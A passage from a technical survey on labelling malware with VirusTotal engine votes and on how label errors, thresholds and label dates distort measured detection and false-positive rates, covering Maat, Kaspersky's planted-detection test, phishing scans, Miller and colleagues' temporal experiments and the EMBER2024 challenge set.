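1. It starts with reports on 24,553 malicious AMD apps and 24,162 Google Play apps that had no detections in any report the team had seen. The team rescanned the apps every two weeks.
2. It calculates how often each engine labels these apps correctly and how consistently it repeats its verdict on the same app. In the study, 18 engines reached 90% for correctness, 44 reached 90% for consistency, and 16 reached both.
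3. It converts each report into numbers. The "naive" version records every engine's verdict as 1 for malicious, 0 for benign and −1 for missing. The "engineered" version uses only the engines that passed both tests in step 2, and adds details such as the report's age, the detection count and the permissions that the app requests.
4. It can then discard the numbers that contribute little to telling malicious and benign apps apart.
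5. It trains a random forest, which is a group of decision trees that vote on the label. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a certain engine flagged the app.

The forest then labels new apps from their scan reports. Forests that used only verdicts did better than those that also used the additional details. With a few exceptions, their labels were about as accurate as those from the best threshold for each date, and their accuracy was steadier. Some of them, trained only on 2018 reports, still worked in November 2019. The best forests tended to rely on three or four engines that had been correct and consistent on the training apps.

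Which engines count as correct depends on the apps tested. On the older hand-labelled set, 11 engines reached 90% accuracy, and on the newer set 37 did. But 90 of the 100 newer apps are benign, so an engine that flagged nothing would also reach 90%. Only ESET-NOD32, Fortinet, Ikarus, McAfee and Symantec's mobile engine reached 90% on both hand-labelled sets, on AMD, and on AMD combined with the Google Play apps.

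Maat's training apps are also unusually easy to separate. An app could enter AMD only if half of the engines flagged it, whereas the Google Play apps had no detections. On reports from 26 April 2019, a forest whose trees each made a single split scored 100% in validation on apps of this kind, against 99.998% for a forest with deeper trees. The software selected the simpler forest because of this difference, which amounts to about a tenth of an app per validation round, and that forest then did worse on the hand-labelled apps.

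Another forest labelled new malware correctly because its trees treated an app as malicious if its report had no verdict from an engine called Babable. The reports for the test malware happened to lack that verdict. A learned rule can thus rely on incidental details of VirusTotal's service, and an evaluation of only the final labels will not reveal this.

### What Maat's labels did for detectors

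Salem and colleagues tested whether better labels produce better detectors. They labelled 6,172 apps from 2018 and 2019 under each rule and trained the Drebin project's detector on each version. They then tested it on the hand-labelled apps, so its score does not depend on engine votes for the test apps. The table gives the average MCC over ten scan dates.

| Rule for the training labels | Older test apps | Test apps from 2019 |
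|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| *t* = 4 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| *t* = 10 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| At least 50% of engines | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| At least 2 of Drebin's 10 engines | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Threshold that best labelled the test apps on each date | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Maat, all engines, 2018 reports | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Maat, all engines, April 2019 reports | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Maat, selected engines, 2018 reports | 0.55 | 0.68 |
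| Maat, selected engines, April 2019 reports | 0.49 | 0.77 |

Every row uses the same apps, features and learning algorithm, so whether this detector works can depend on the labelling rule alone. The 50% rule probably failed because so few of these recent apps were flagged by half of the engines that the detector had almost no apps labelled as malware to learn from.

Maat's advantage is clearest on the older apps. On the 2019 apps, the rule *t* = 4 did about as well. That test had ten malicious apps, so the differences between 0.68 and 0.78 mean little. A researcher who can't build a learned rule does better with *t* = 4 than with *t* = 1 or *t* = 10.

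Salem and colleagues conclude that accurate labels make an effective detector more likely but do not guarantee one. Maat's two all-engine versions labelled the older hand-labelled apps almost equally well, yet the detectors trained on their labels scored 0.51 and 0.32. The learning algorithm also mattered. On the 2019 apps, three other algorithms averaged 0.43, 0.64 and 0.89.

### Kaspersky's planted detections

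Verdicts alone can't prove that one vendor copies another, so Kaspersky Lab planted a mistake and watched whether it spread.

The idea came from a German computer magazine, as Kaspersky analyst Magnus Kalkuhl explains in Securelist's *On the way to better testing*. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged it.

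Kaspersky then created 20 harmless files and added false detections for ten of them. It uploaded all 20 repeatedly over the next few days. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten files. Reuters (2015) gave matching figures for the number of files, the number of companies and the time taken. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) confuses this test with the German magazine's and attributes the ten files to the magazine.

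A file could reach 15 detections, including Kaspersky's own. It would then count as malware at every threshold from 2 to 15, the whole range that worked for plain files in the later test by Zhu and colleagues.

However, 14 is the maximum, not the average. The antivirus company ESET, whose engine had not flagged the files, criticised the test in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). Several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had merely called them suspicious. At least two products reportedly also flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler and settings. That would point to a heuristic about the compiler, although ESET suggested that Kaspersky's false detections might have prompted vendors to create that heuristic.

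The ten files without planted detections could have largely settled whether other engines copied detections or relied on heuristics. If those engines had not flagged the ten files, heuristics would be a poor explanation for their detections of the other files. Kalkuhl gives no results for the ten, and concedes that aggressive heuristics probably caused some of the false alarms. Copying is likely given the test results, but they do not show how many of the 14 companies copied.

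Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that false alarms can spread from vendor to vendor and that validating samples with multiple scanners is likely to mislead.

Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a similar test but did not plant a detection. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent a testing laboratory two slightly modified files and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web never flagged them. The increase could come from copying or from heuristics that some vendors updated later. The account relies on Sharov's memory of events at least three years earlier.

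Vendors may copy each other's verdicts less today. Security executives told Reuters in 2015 that companies had become less willing to trust a competitor's verdict and were working harder to remove false alarms. One reason was sabotage. In 2013, Microsoft found that somebody had altered thousands of legitimate files to look malicious, apparently to trick antivirus products into blocking the originals. Two anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of running such campaigns against competitors. Kaspersky denied it, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the Microsoft case.

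### Phishing pages behave differently from files

VirusTotal also checks web addresses, using a different group of scanners. *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested 68 of these scanners on phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. The researchers put up 36 phishing sites on newly registered addresses, half copying the login page of PayPal and half that of the IRS, the US tax authority. They discarded anything a visitor might type in.

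During the first two weeks, only 15 of the 68 vendors detected any of the sites. The best three, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet, each detected the same 26 of the 36 sites. The PayPal sites were identical except for their addresses, so it is unclear why a vendor would detect 14 of them and miss four.

At least ten vendors flagged every PayPal site in the first week. None flagged an IRS site until the researchers had submitted the sites directly to individual vendors, so no threshold could have labelled an IRS site malicious in the first week. PayPal is a much more common target, so the vendors had probably seen many pages similar to the PayPal sites.

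The results for sites were also harder to read correctly than those for files. VirusTotal's database showed the findings of one scan only after somebody requested another. A PayPal site that the researchers submitted only once still had no malicious verdicts four weeks later. File reports don't seem to have this delay, since half of the files in the daily scans by Zhu and colleagues had detections on the day they were first submitted.

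VirusTotal's results for web pages were often weaker than those from the vendors' own services. Eight vendors' own services detected a page that their VirusTotal versions had missed, and only Netcraft then passed the detection on to VirusTotal. For most file engines, however, the VirusTotal version detected more than the desktop product.

In the third week, Peng and colleagues replaced the phishing pages with blank ones, but the number of malicious verdicts did not fall. A website's content can change while its address stays the same, so an old verdict may have been right when the vendor made it. A file identified by its hash can't change this way, so researchers should not apply web-address detection rates or waiting times to files.

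### Few originals, few threats and no history

These tests used many samples from only a few originals. The 120 ransomware files come from four programs, the 80 disguised harmless files from two, and the 36 phishing sites from two pages. An engine that recognises one of the four ransomware programs may detect every copy of it, so the results for those copies are not independent.

Even when the test files are independent, small samples give imprecise estimates of a rule's accuracy. If a rule mislabels none of 156 harmless programs, its true error rate on such programs could still be as high as about 1.9%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval (roughly 3/156). That is too imprecise for checking labels in a study that measures false positive rates of 1% or less. If a rule finds nine of ten malicious apps, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

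The tests also cover a narrow range of threats. Zhu and colleagues used ransomware, which is clearly malware, so their tests avoid the disputes over adware and similar software. The Android apps cover more kinds of behaviour, but their labels depend on what the analyst counts as malware.

Zhu and colleagues, Kaspersky, and Peng and colleagues also created new files for their tests. New malware is harder to detect than malware that has circulated for a year. New harmless programs should also cause more false alarms than established ones, because they cannot yet be on vendors' lists of known clean files. Yet the plain harmless programs in the test by Zhu and colleagues caused hardly any, which is encouraging for ordinary undisguised software.

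Despite these differences, detection was better for more familiar threats in every test that measured it. Engines detected more ransomware after three months than on the first day, older malicious apps had more detections than new ones, and vendors caught copies of PayPal's website before copies of the IRS's. An engine's reputation was a weak guide to its accuracy in both tests on files. Several respected Windows engines flagged most of the disguised harmless programs, and only five of the ten engines chosen for Drebin were among the 18 that Maat found to be correct.

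Thresholds of 3 or 4 did well on both the plain Windows programs and the 2019 Android apps. They don't protect against errors when many engines make the same mistake, either because they all flag the same kind of obfuscation or because a false detection spreads from one vendor to the next.

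## The arithmetic of scoring a detector against wrong labels

A wrong label can make a correct detection count as a false positive, as with the password stealer labelled from its day 1 scan. It can also make a missed malicious file count as a correct answer, so the measured rates can differ from the true ones. Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls the results "apparent" performance because they measure agreement with the older test, not with the patient's true condition.

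### When label errors and detector errors are independent

The measured rates depend on five numbers:

- π, the share of files that are malicious
- *a*, the share of malicious files that the dataset labels benign
- *b*, the share of benign files that the dataset labels malicious
- *D*, the detector's true detection rate
- *F*, its true false positive rate

Assume that the detector's errors are independent of the label errors once a file's nature is given. It then catches mislabelled malware as often as other malware, and flags mislabelled benign files as often as other benign files. Counting the flagged files in each labelled class gives

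measured detection rate = [π(1 − *a*)*D* + (1 − π)*bF*] / [π(1 − *a*) + (1 − π)*b*]

measured false positive rate = [π*aD* + (1 − π)(1 − *b*)*F*] / [π*a* + (1 − π)(1 − *b*)].

The measured detection rate and the measured false positive rate are both weighted averages of the detector's true detection rate, *D*, and its true false positive rate, *F*. If *u* is the share of files labelled malicious that are actually benign, and *w* is the share of files labelled benign that are actually malware, the measured detection rate is (1 − *u*)*D* + *uF* and the measured false positive rate is (1 − *w*)*F* + *wD*.

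In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, 2% of the malware (200 files) is labelled benign and all other labels are correct. A detector with a true detection rate of 95% and a true false positive rate of 0.1% flags 190 of the 200 mislabelled files and 10 of the benign ones, which is 200 of the 10,200 files labelled benign. Its measured false positive rate is therefore 1.96%, almost 20 times the true rate. Its measured detection rate is still 95%.

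The opposite error distorts the measurements much less. If the dataset labels 2% of the benign files malicious, the measured detection rate falls from 95% to 93.1% and the false positive rate stays at 0.1%.

A better detector can even look worse. A detector that catches 99% of malware, with the same 10 false alarms, would have a measured false positive rate of 2.04%. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a study of tests for the gut infection campylobacter, describes the same problem in medical testing. Culture, which means growing bacteria from a sample, misses some infections but almost never gives a false alarm. If a new test finds an infection that culture missed, researchers who treat culture results as correct will count it as a false positive.

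The measured false positive rate also depends on the mix of malicious and benign files. With 1,000 malicious files instead of 10,000, it would be 0.29% in the main example. With perfect labels, neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate depends on the mix, but Foody (2023) shows in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that this no longer holds when the labels contain errors.

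### Why low false positive rates suffer most

The next table keeps the 200 mislabelled files and the detection rate of 95%, and changes only the true false positive rate.

| True false positive rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 2.84% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.96% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1.87% | 187 |

The mislabelled malware adds nearly two percentage points to the measured false alarm rate in every row. This matters little when the true rate is 10%, but when the true rate is 0.1%, the mislabelled files account for almost all of the measured rate. Cutting the true rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would be a large improvement for users, but it would barely change the measured rate.

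Detectors in use need false-alarm rates as low as those at the bottom of this table. At a rate of 0.1%, a company that scans a million harmless files a day gets 1,000 false alarms a day. Joyce and colleagues write that many tasks need a rate below 0.1%, and *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) puts the range of interest between 0.001% and 0.1%.

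Developers usually choose a target false-positive rate and adjust the detector's cut-off to meet it, as *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes. With the labels in the example, a measured rate of 0.1% allows only 10 flags among the 10,200 files labelled benign. If the errors are independent, even a detector that separates malware from benign files perfectly can then catch at most about 5% of the 200 mislabelled files, and so about 5% of all malware.

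Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, measured the effect on Amazon data about fraudulent accounts. Accounts that Amazon identified as fraudulent only after 1 January kept the label "legitimate", much like malware that engines recognise late. The measured false positive rate was 2.9% when the actual rate was 1%, and 11.7% when the actual rate was 8%.

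A developer who trusts such a measurement sets the cut-off too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) has an example in which the scores of two classes follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and 15% of the files labelled as the lower class belong to the upper one. A cut-off chosen for a measured false positive rate of 5% has a true false positive rate of about 0.6%. It catches only 30% of the upper class, while a cut-off with a true rate of 5% would catch 64%.

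### When the detector misses what the engines missed

The convenient assumption that a detector's errors are independent of the label errors is often a poor one. Malware that engines fail to recognise may also be hard for a learned detector to recognise, especially one trained on the engines' verdicts.

Let *m* be the share of mislabelled malware that the detector flags. If every benign file is labelled correctly, the measured detection rate is (*D* − *am*)/(1 − *a*), and the measured false positive rate is [π*am* + (1 − π)*F*]/[π*a* + 1 − π]. Every detector in the table below actually flags 95% of malware and 0.1% of benign files.

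| Mislabelled files flagged, of 200 | Measured detection rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 94.9% | 2.06% |
| 190 (independent errors) | 95.0% | 1.96% |
| 100 | 95.9% | 1.08% |
| 0 (misses all the files the engines missed) | 96.9% | 0.10% |

A test like this rewards detectors for imitating the engines. The detector in the first row catches everything that existing antivirus products miss, so it would be the most useful addition to them, but it gets the worst score. The detector in the last row gets the best score even though it catches none of the malware they miss.

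Real detectors seem to fall between independence and full imitation. Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on the 6,315 EMBER2024 files that no engine had flagged at first. Its AUC was 0.954 on these files and 0.997 on the ordinary test set, so it performed worse on them but still ranked most of them above benign files.

AUC gives another way to check whether label errors are independent of the detector's scores. Suppose a share *w* of the files labelled benign are malware and get the same scores as other malware. Each then has an even chance of outscoring a file labelled malware, so even a perfect detector can't exceed an AUC of 1 − *w*/2. The baseline for the 2018 version of EMBER has an AUC of 0.996, so with independent errors, at most 0.8% of the test files labelled benign could be malware. Yet Corlătescu and colleagues found that 5.3% of the dataset's benign files later received malware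 tags. Either most of those files are adware or false alarms, or the detector gave low scores to much of the malware that the engines had missed.

Medical tests can also share errors. In the COVID-19 studies that Obradović examines, researchers compared a rapid test with a laboratory PCR test, using swabs from the same part of the body. If the virus is absent from that spot, both tests will probably miss the infection. In one study, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Assuming that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false alarms, Obradović estimates that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%.

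Foody gives the extreme example of a classifier that decides by coin toss and is scored against labels of which 30% are wrong. If half the cases are positive and every label error coincides with one of the classifier's errors, the classifier appears to be right 80% of the time in each class.

### How two detectors can change rank

Suppose detector A misses all 200 mislabelled files, while detector B's errors are independent of the label errors.

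| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True detection rate | 95% | 96% |
| True false positive rate | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Measured detection rate | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Measured false positive rate | 0.2% | 2.0% |

B is better on both measures, although A seems better. Testing on more files of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident that A is better.

Wrong labels do not always have this effect. If every file's label has the same chance η of being wrong, a detector with a true error rate *e* has an expected measured error rate of η + (1 − 2η)*e*. With η = 2%, true error rates of 4% and 5% become 5.8% and 6.8%. The gap shrinks slightly, but the order stays the same. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random noise of this kind preserves the expected ranking in general.

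*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten popular test sets, but correcting them did not change how the models ranked. Rankings based on engine votes are at greater risk of being wrong if some detectors have learned to miss the same files as the engines and others have not.

### Files left out of the test

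Discarding grey-zone files can make a score misleading even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose a benchmark keeps 80% of the malware, of which a detector catches 99%, and discards the other 20%, of which it would catch 70%. The benchmark reports 99%, but the true detection rate is

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% = 93.2%.

The detector misses 6.8% of all malware, although the benchmark shows it missing only 1%. A second detector that catches 98% of the kept malware and 90% of the discarded malware catches 96.4% overall, compared with 93.2% for the first, but it scores lower on the benchmark because the benchmark includes only the kept malware.

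Benign files have the same problem, because a false alarm from a single engine can exclude a file from the dataset. If 5% of benign files are discarded, and the detector flags 2% of those and 0.1% of the files kept, its false positive rate across all benign files is 0.195%, nearly double the reported 0.1%.

The reported score doesn't measure how the detector performs on the discarded files. If 20% of the malware was discarded and the reported detection rate is 99%, the true rate could be anywhere from 79.2% to 99.2%. Even calculating this range requires knowing how much of the grey zone is malware. Benchmark makers could narrow the range by publishing the discarded files and having analysts examine a random sample.

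### What known error rates can correct

If the label error rates are known, the share of malicious files is the easiest quantity to recover. Let *q* be the share of files labelled malicious. Then

π = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the main example, *q* is 49% and *a* is 2%, which gives the correct share of 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The formula works whether or not the detector shares the labels' errors, because it doesn't involve the detector.

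Recovering the detector's own rates does require independence. With measured rates *D*′ and *F*′, the solution is

*D* = [(1 − *w*)*D*′ − *uF*′] / (1 − *u* − *w*)

*F* = [(1 − *u*)*F*′ − *wD*′] / (1 − *u* − *w*).

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested an equivalent medical correction in simulations. The correction was accurate when the errors were independent and failed when they were clearly correlated. It could also give impossible results, such as a detection rate above 100%, when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease.

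At low false positive rates, the correction also needs very accurate values for the label errors. In the main example, the researcher sees 9,800 files labelled malicious and a measured false positive rate of 1.96%. The corrected rate is 0.1% if *a* is 2%, 0.2% if *a* is 1.9%, and 0.003% if *a* is 2.1%. If *a* is 2.2%, the corrected rate is negative. Estimating *a* to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take a random sample of about 75,000 malicious files with reliable reference labels, far more than analysts can examine by hand.

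In *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid reference labels by scoring engines against their own majority vote and then correcting for the vote's errors. In a simulation with five engines that missed most malware, one engine's false positive rate was 0.06% but was measured as about 9%, and the correction did not help. With 35 engines, the correction reduced the relative error from 36% to 2%.

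However, the method assumes that the engines are independent. On real VirusTotal data, it gave Kaspersky a false positive rate of about 19%, which seems implausibly high. More likely, the majority vote mislabelled as benign many files that Kaspersky had correctly flagged.

Unless the detector's errors are independent of the label errors, known label error rates give only a range for each of its true rates. In the main example, the 200 flagged files labelled benign could all be malware or all be harmless, so the true false positive rate could be from 0 to 2% and the detection rate from 93.1% to 95.1%. For the detector that missed everything the engines missed, the ranges are 0 to 0.1% and 95.0% to 95.1%. If only malware is mislabelled, a low measured false positive rate is good evidence of few false alarms, but a high one may come from false alarms or from malware that the engines missed.

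Using the detector itself to find and correct suspicious test labels can make its measured false positive rate too low. Tittelfitz proves this for the case where only bad cases are mislabelled and their true share is known. Relabelling the highest-scoring "good" cases until the share of bad labels matches the true share never overestimates the false positive rate, and no other method that makes the same number of relabelling errors underestimates it more. On the Amazon data, this method gave a rate of zero when the true rate was 1%. Letting a group of separately trained models vote on the labels gave 0.2%, though voting was nearly exact on several public datasets with artificial label errors.

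## Evaluations repeated with other label dates and thresholds

Researchers can measure how much labels affect a detector's score by repeating an evaluation and changing only the labels. Miller and colleagues did this with label dates, using 1.1 million programs that users submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, about 1% of all submissions in that period.

They trained an initial detector on the first year's files. From January 2013, they trained a new one every week on the files seen so far and tested it on the following week's files. Each detector was a logistic regression that used a program's structure and its behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files.

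The final labels came from rescans in February and March 2015, at least eight months after each file first appeared. A file was labelled malicious if at least four of 32 engines flagged it. Files that already had ten or more detections were not rescanned, because counts rarely fell far enough to change the label. Among files with several scans, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and 0.25% lost at least five.

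### Older training files and older training labels

Suppose a password stealer appears in March 2013 and no engine detects it, but by 2015 most engines do. A researcher trains a detector on files up to the end of March 2013 and tests it on files from April, which include a variant of the stealer. The training files are older than the test files, so this is a proper chronological split. But if the researcher uses the 2015 label for training, the detector learns that the stealer is malicious, and the variant is easy to catch. In real use, the detector would have learned that the stealer was benign, because no engine detected it in March 2013.

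Miller and colleagues compared three ways of running the test. Cross-validation, the most common method at the time, randomly divides files into training and test sets.

| Method | Training files | Training labels | Detection rate at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | can be newer than the test files | final | 92% |
| Chronological split | older than the test files | final | 91% |
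| Chronological split with temporal label consistency | older than the test files | available on the training date | 72% |

The detector appears to miss 9% of malware when it is trained with labels from the future, but it misses 28% when it is trained with the labels available at the time. Putting the files in chronological order lowered the score by one percentage point, and doing the same with the labels lowered it by another 19. On this data, a chronological split therefore removes very little of the error if the training files still have mature labels.

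Some of the 19 points could come from old scan reports that nobody had updated with a rescan. To estimate the effect of regular rescans, Miller and colleagues revealed each file's final label a fixed time after its first submission. They report these results at a 1% false positive rate.

| Training labels | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| From scans available on the training date | 76% |
| Final label once a file is four weeks old | 80% |
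| Final label once a file is one week old | 84% |
| Final label for every file | 92% |

The figures of 80% and 84% are upper limits, because engines may need much longer than a week or a month to recognise a file. Even so, the detector with one-week-old final labels scores eight points lower than the one with final labels for everything, and the two differ only in their labels for files from the past week. New malware often seems to resemble malware from the previous few days, which has the least reliable labels.

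### Simulated reviewers and a late scan as the truth

Miller and colleagues also tested whether human experts could make up for immature labels. They simulated the experts by revealing the final label of each file the system submitted for review. These were files that no engine had detected and that the system's current detector rated as suspicious, but not suspicious enough to label malicious automatically.

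With an average of 10 reviews a day, the detection rate at a 0.5% false positive rate rose from 72% to 77%. With 80 a day, it rose to 89%, close to the rate when every training file had its final label. The collection averages about 1,200 new files a day, so 80 reviews cover roughly one file in 15. When the simulated reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign files as malware, the detection rate was still 82%.

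However, these reviewers only reveal the result of a late scan, and the test labels come from the same late scans. If the engines of 2015 shared a mistake, the detector would learn it from the reviewers' labels and be marked correct for repeating it. The same applies to the score of 91% with future labels. Some of the 19-point gap may come from learning the later engines' labelling practices, such as a new policy on adware, and the experiment can't separate this from learning to recognise malware.

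Miller and colleagues note that this method also favours the engines, because each engine's false alarms count towards the final labels used to score it.

In the same data, 68,086 files had no detections when they first appeared, and 6,873 of these (10%) later received malicious labels. With 80 reviews a day and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 42% of the 6,873 files, less than half the share it caught of all malware. It also raised more false alarms on files that were new to it. At a setting with a 1% false positive rate overall, it flagged 2% of the benign files that had no detections when they first appeared.

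### Label dates in later evaluations

Many later researchers ordered their files by date but did not do the same for their labels. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the evaluation by Pendlebury and colleagues, warns that biased tests can hide a performance drop of up to 50%. Its rules require training apps to be older than test apps, malicious and benign apps to come from the same periods, and the share of malware in the test to be realistic, but none of them covers the date of the labels.

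*Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) follows the same practice. Its training files are older than its test files, and each malicious file has at least ten detections. The collection stops at December 2021 so that the labels have about a year to settle. This delay is sensible for the test labels, but it gives the training files labels that nobody would have had on the training date.

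EMBER2024 also uses training labels that were not available when its training period ended. Its training files date from before 22 September 2024 and its test files from after that. A file can get a benign label only from a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, so a benign training file from 21 September was labelled on 21 October or later, well into the test period. Every benign label from the last four weeks of training data therefore comes from a scan made after the training period. A company that trained a detector on 22 September could not have used those labels, so the baseline's published scores may be somewhat higher than a new detector would achieve in real use.

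*Towards more realistic evaluations* (Botacin and Gomes, 2024) examines what happens when correct labels arrive late. Botacin and Gomes order Drebin's apps by first submission and divide them into 250 periods of 500 apps. A program monitors the detector's errors and retrains it when they suggest that malware has changed. The paper measures users' exposure by counting each malicious app once for every period in which the detector misses it, so an app missed for five periods adds five to the total.

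Retraining with immediate labels cut exposure by about half. Exposure was 50% higher than with immediate labels when labels arrived 61 or 81 periods late, depending on the monitoring program. Retraining no longer helped when delays were longer. Botacin and Gomes trained a second detector to supply provisional labels until the correct ones arrived. These "pseudo-labels" cancelled the effect of short delays but only part of the effect of long ones.

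These delays represent queues at an antivirus company, and the labels are correct when they arrive. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, labels were available at once but often wrong. In both experiments, detectors performed much worse when correct labels came late, but a 50% rise in exposure can't be compared with a 19-point fall in the detection rate.

Recent work aims to reduce the number of labels needed. *ADAPT* (2025) also cites labelling delays as a reason to use pseudo-labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) updates detectors for Android and Windows by choosing the most useful files to label, much as the simulated reviewers did. With 10% of the files labelled, the detectors performed almost as well as with all the labels, and adding pseudo-labels helped further. None of these studies compares early VirusTotal labels with late ones,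 so the 19-point figure still depends on one experiment with one type of detector and files from 2012 to 2014.

### Malware that every engine missed on the first day

EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" for testing detectors on malware that the engines recognised late. Its 6,315 files had no detections in their first report but met the dataset's rule for malicious files when rescanned at least 30 days later. Joyce and colleagues excluded these files, and any near-duplicates from the same week, from the training set and the ordinary test set.

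They tested a baseline detector built with LightGBM, which combines hundreds of small decision trees. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC). A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the proportion of malware in the test set. The baseline scored 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge set.

Part of this drop occurs because malware makes up 50% of the ordinary test but only 2% of the challenge test, regardless of how hard the files are. The ordinary test has 303,000 malicious and 303,000 benign files. The challenge test uses the same benign files but only 6,315 malicious ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector raises 3,030 false alarms in either test. In the ordinary test, it catches 94.48% of the malware, about 286,000 files, which gives a precision of 99%. If it caught the same percentage of the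 malware in the challenge test, it would make 5,966 correct detections and have a precision of 66%.

Another test by Joyce and colleagues helps to show how much of the drop the smaller share of malware explains. They combined the 303,000 benign files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that do not appear in the training set. Malware made up 0.9% of this test set, and the PR AUC was 0.899. For a given detector and type of malware, PR AUC rises with the share of malware. So unless these new families are easier to detect than ordinary malware, the baseline would score at least 0.899 on ordinary malware if it made up 2% of the files. The smaller share then explains at most about a quarter of the drop from 0.997 to 0.572, and the rest comes from the challenge files.

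The fall in the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC) from 0.997 to 0.954 supports this, because that measure doesn't depend on the share of malware in the test. On average, an ordinary malicious file scores below about 940 of the 303,000 benign files, while a challenge file scores below about 13,900. Joyce and colleagues consider ROC AUC misleading for such an unbalanced test, and it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would see. But it is the fairer of the two measures for comparing how hard two sets of malware are to detect.

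The choice of measure also affects which file types look difficult. The table shows the challenge results for six detectors, each trained on one file type.

| File type | Share of malware in the test | PR AUC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| .NET programs | 2.6% | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| PDF files | 11.8% | 0.784 | 0.907 |
| 32-bit Windows programs | 1.8% | 0.665 | 0.969 |
| Linux programs | 11.4% | 0.601 | 0.931 |
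| 64-bit Windows programs | 1.3% | 0.465 | 0.950 |
| Android apps | 1.1% | 0.237 | 0.910 |

PDF files have the second-best PR AUC and the worst ROC AUC. Their PR AUC is high largely because malware makes up nearly 12% of the test set. The Android result is also uncertain because there are only 256 malicious apps, against 24,000 benign ones. A detector trained on all six file types had a PR AUC of 0.764 on the same apps, although its ROC AUC was lower, at 0.870.

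The challenge set is probably easier than the situation it represents. Its files come from all 64 weeks of collection, 52 of which belong to the training period. The detector may therefore have trained on relatives of a challenge file that appeared months after the file itself, with labels that had matured. A company that encountered the file on its first day would not have had those later relatives or matured labels.

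### Files that are never detected

A malicious file enters the challenge set only if engines eventually detect it. If none does, EMBER2024 labels it benign and counts a detector's flag as a false positive.

Some malware has no detections at all. *AndroTruth* (2025) collects Android malware from experts' technical reports, so its labels do not depend on detection counts. Some of its samples from the Gigabud family have no detections, while every sample from another family, Cookiethief, has more than 42. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), which introduces a dataset of macOS programs, reports that some files with no detections later turned out to be connected with malicious behaviour. It therefore calls files with no detections "undetected" and rates how likely each is to be benign, based on signs that the software is trustworthy.

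Even a few of these files could lower the challenge score considerably. If 0.5% of the 303,000 files labelled benign, or 1,515, are malware that no engine detects, a detector that recognises all malware might score them higher than the challenge files. Its measured precision would then be only 68% once it had flagged half of the challenge files. In the ordinary test, the same 1,515 files would hardly matter, because 303,000 files are labelled malicious. Nobody knows how many such files the benign class contains, so some of the fall to 0.572 could come from correct detections that the labels count as mistakes.

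### Five detectors on APIGraph and Transcendent

Changing the threshold can also change a detector's score. Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on apps from 2014 to 2018 in APIGraph (threshold *t* = 15) and Transcendent (*t* = 4). Drebin and DeepDrebin use the same app features with different learning algorithms. MalScan analyses which functions in an app call one another. RAMDA mainly uses permissions and sensitive functions, and HCC also learns from malware families.

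Detectors were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, averaged over the months of the test period. This average is called the area under time (AUT). The table gives the mean AUT of four tests, each using a detector trained on one year's data and tested on the next year's.

| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
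| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Every detector scored between 0.16 and 0.20 higher on APIGraph. The stricter threshold could explain this, since malware that 15 engines recognise should be easier to detect, but the datasets also differ in where their apps come from and how those apps are dated.

### The same datasets rebuilt at other thresholds

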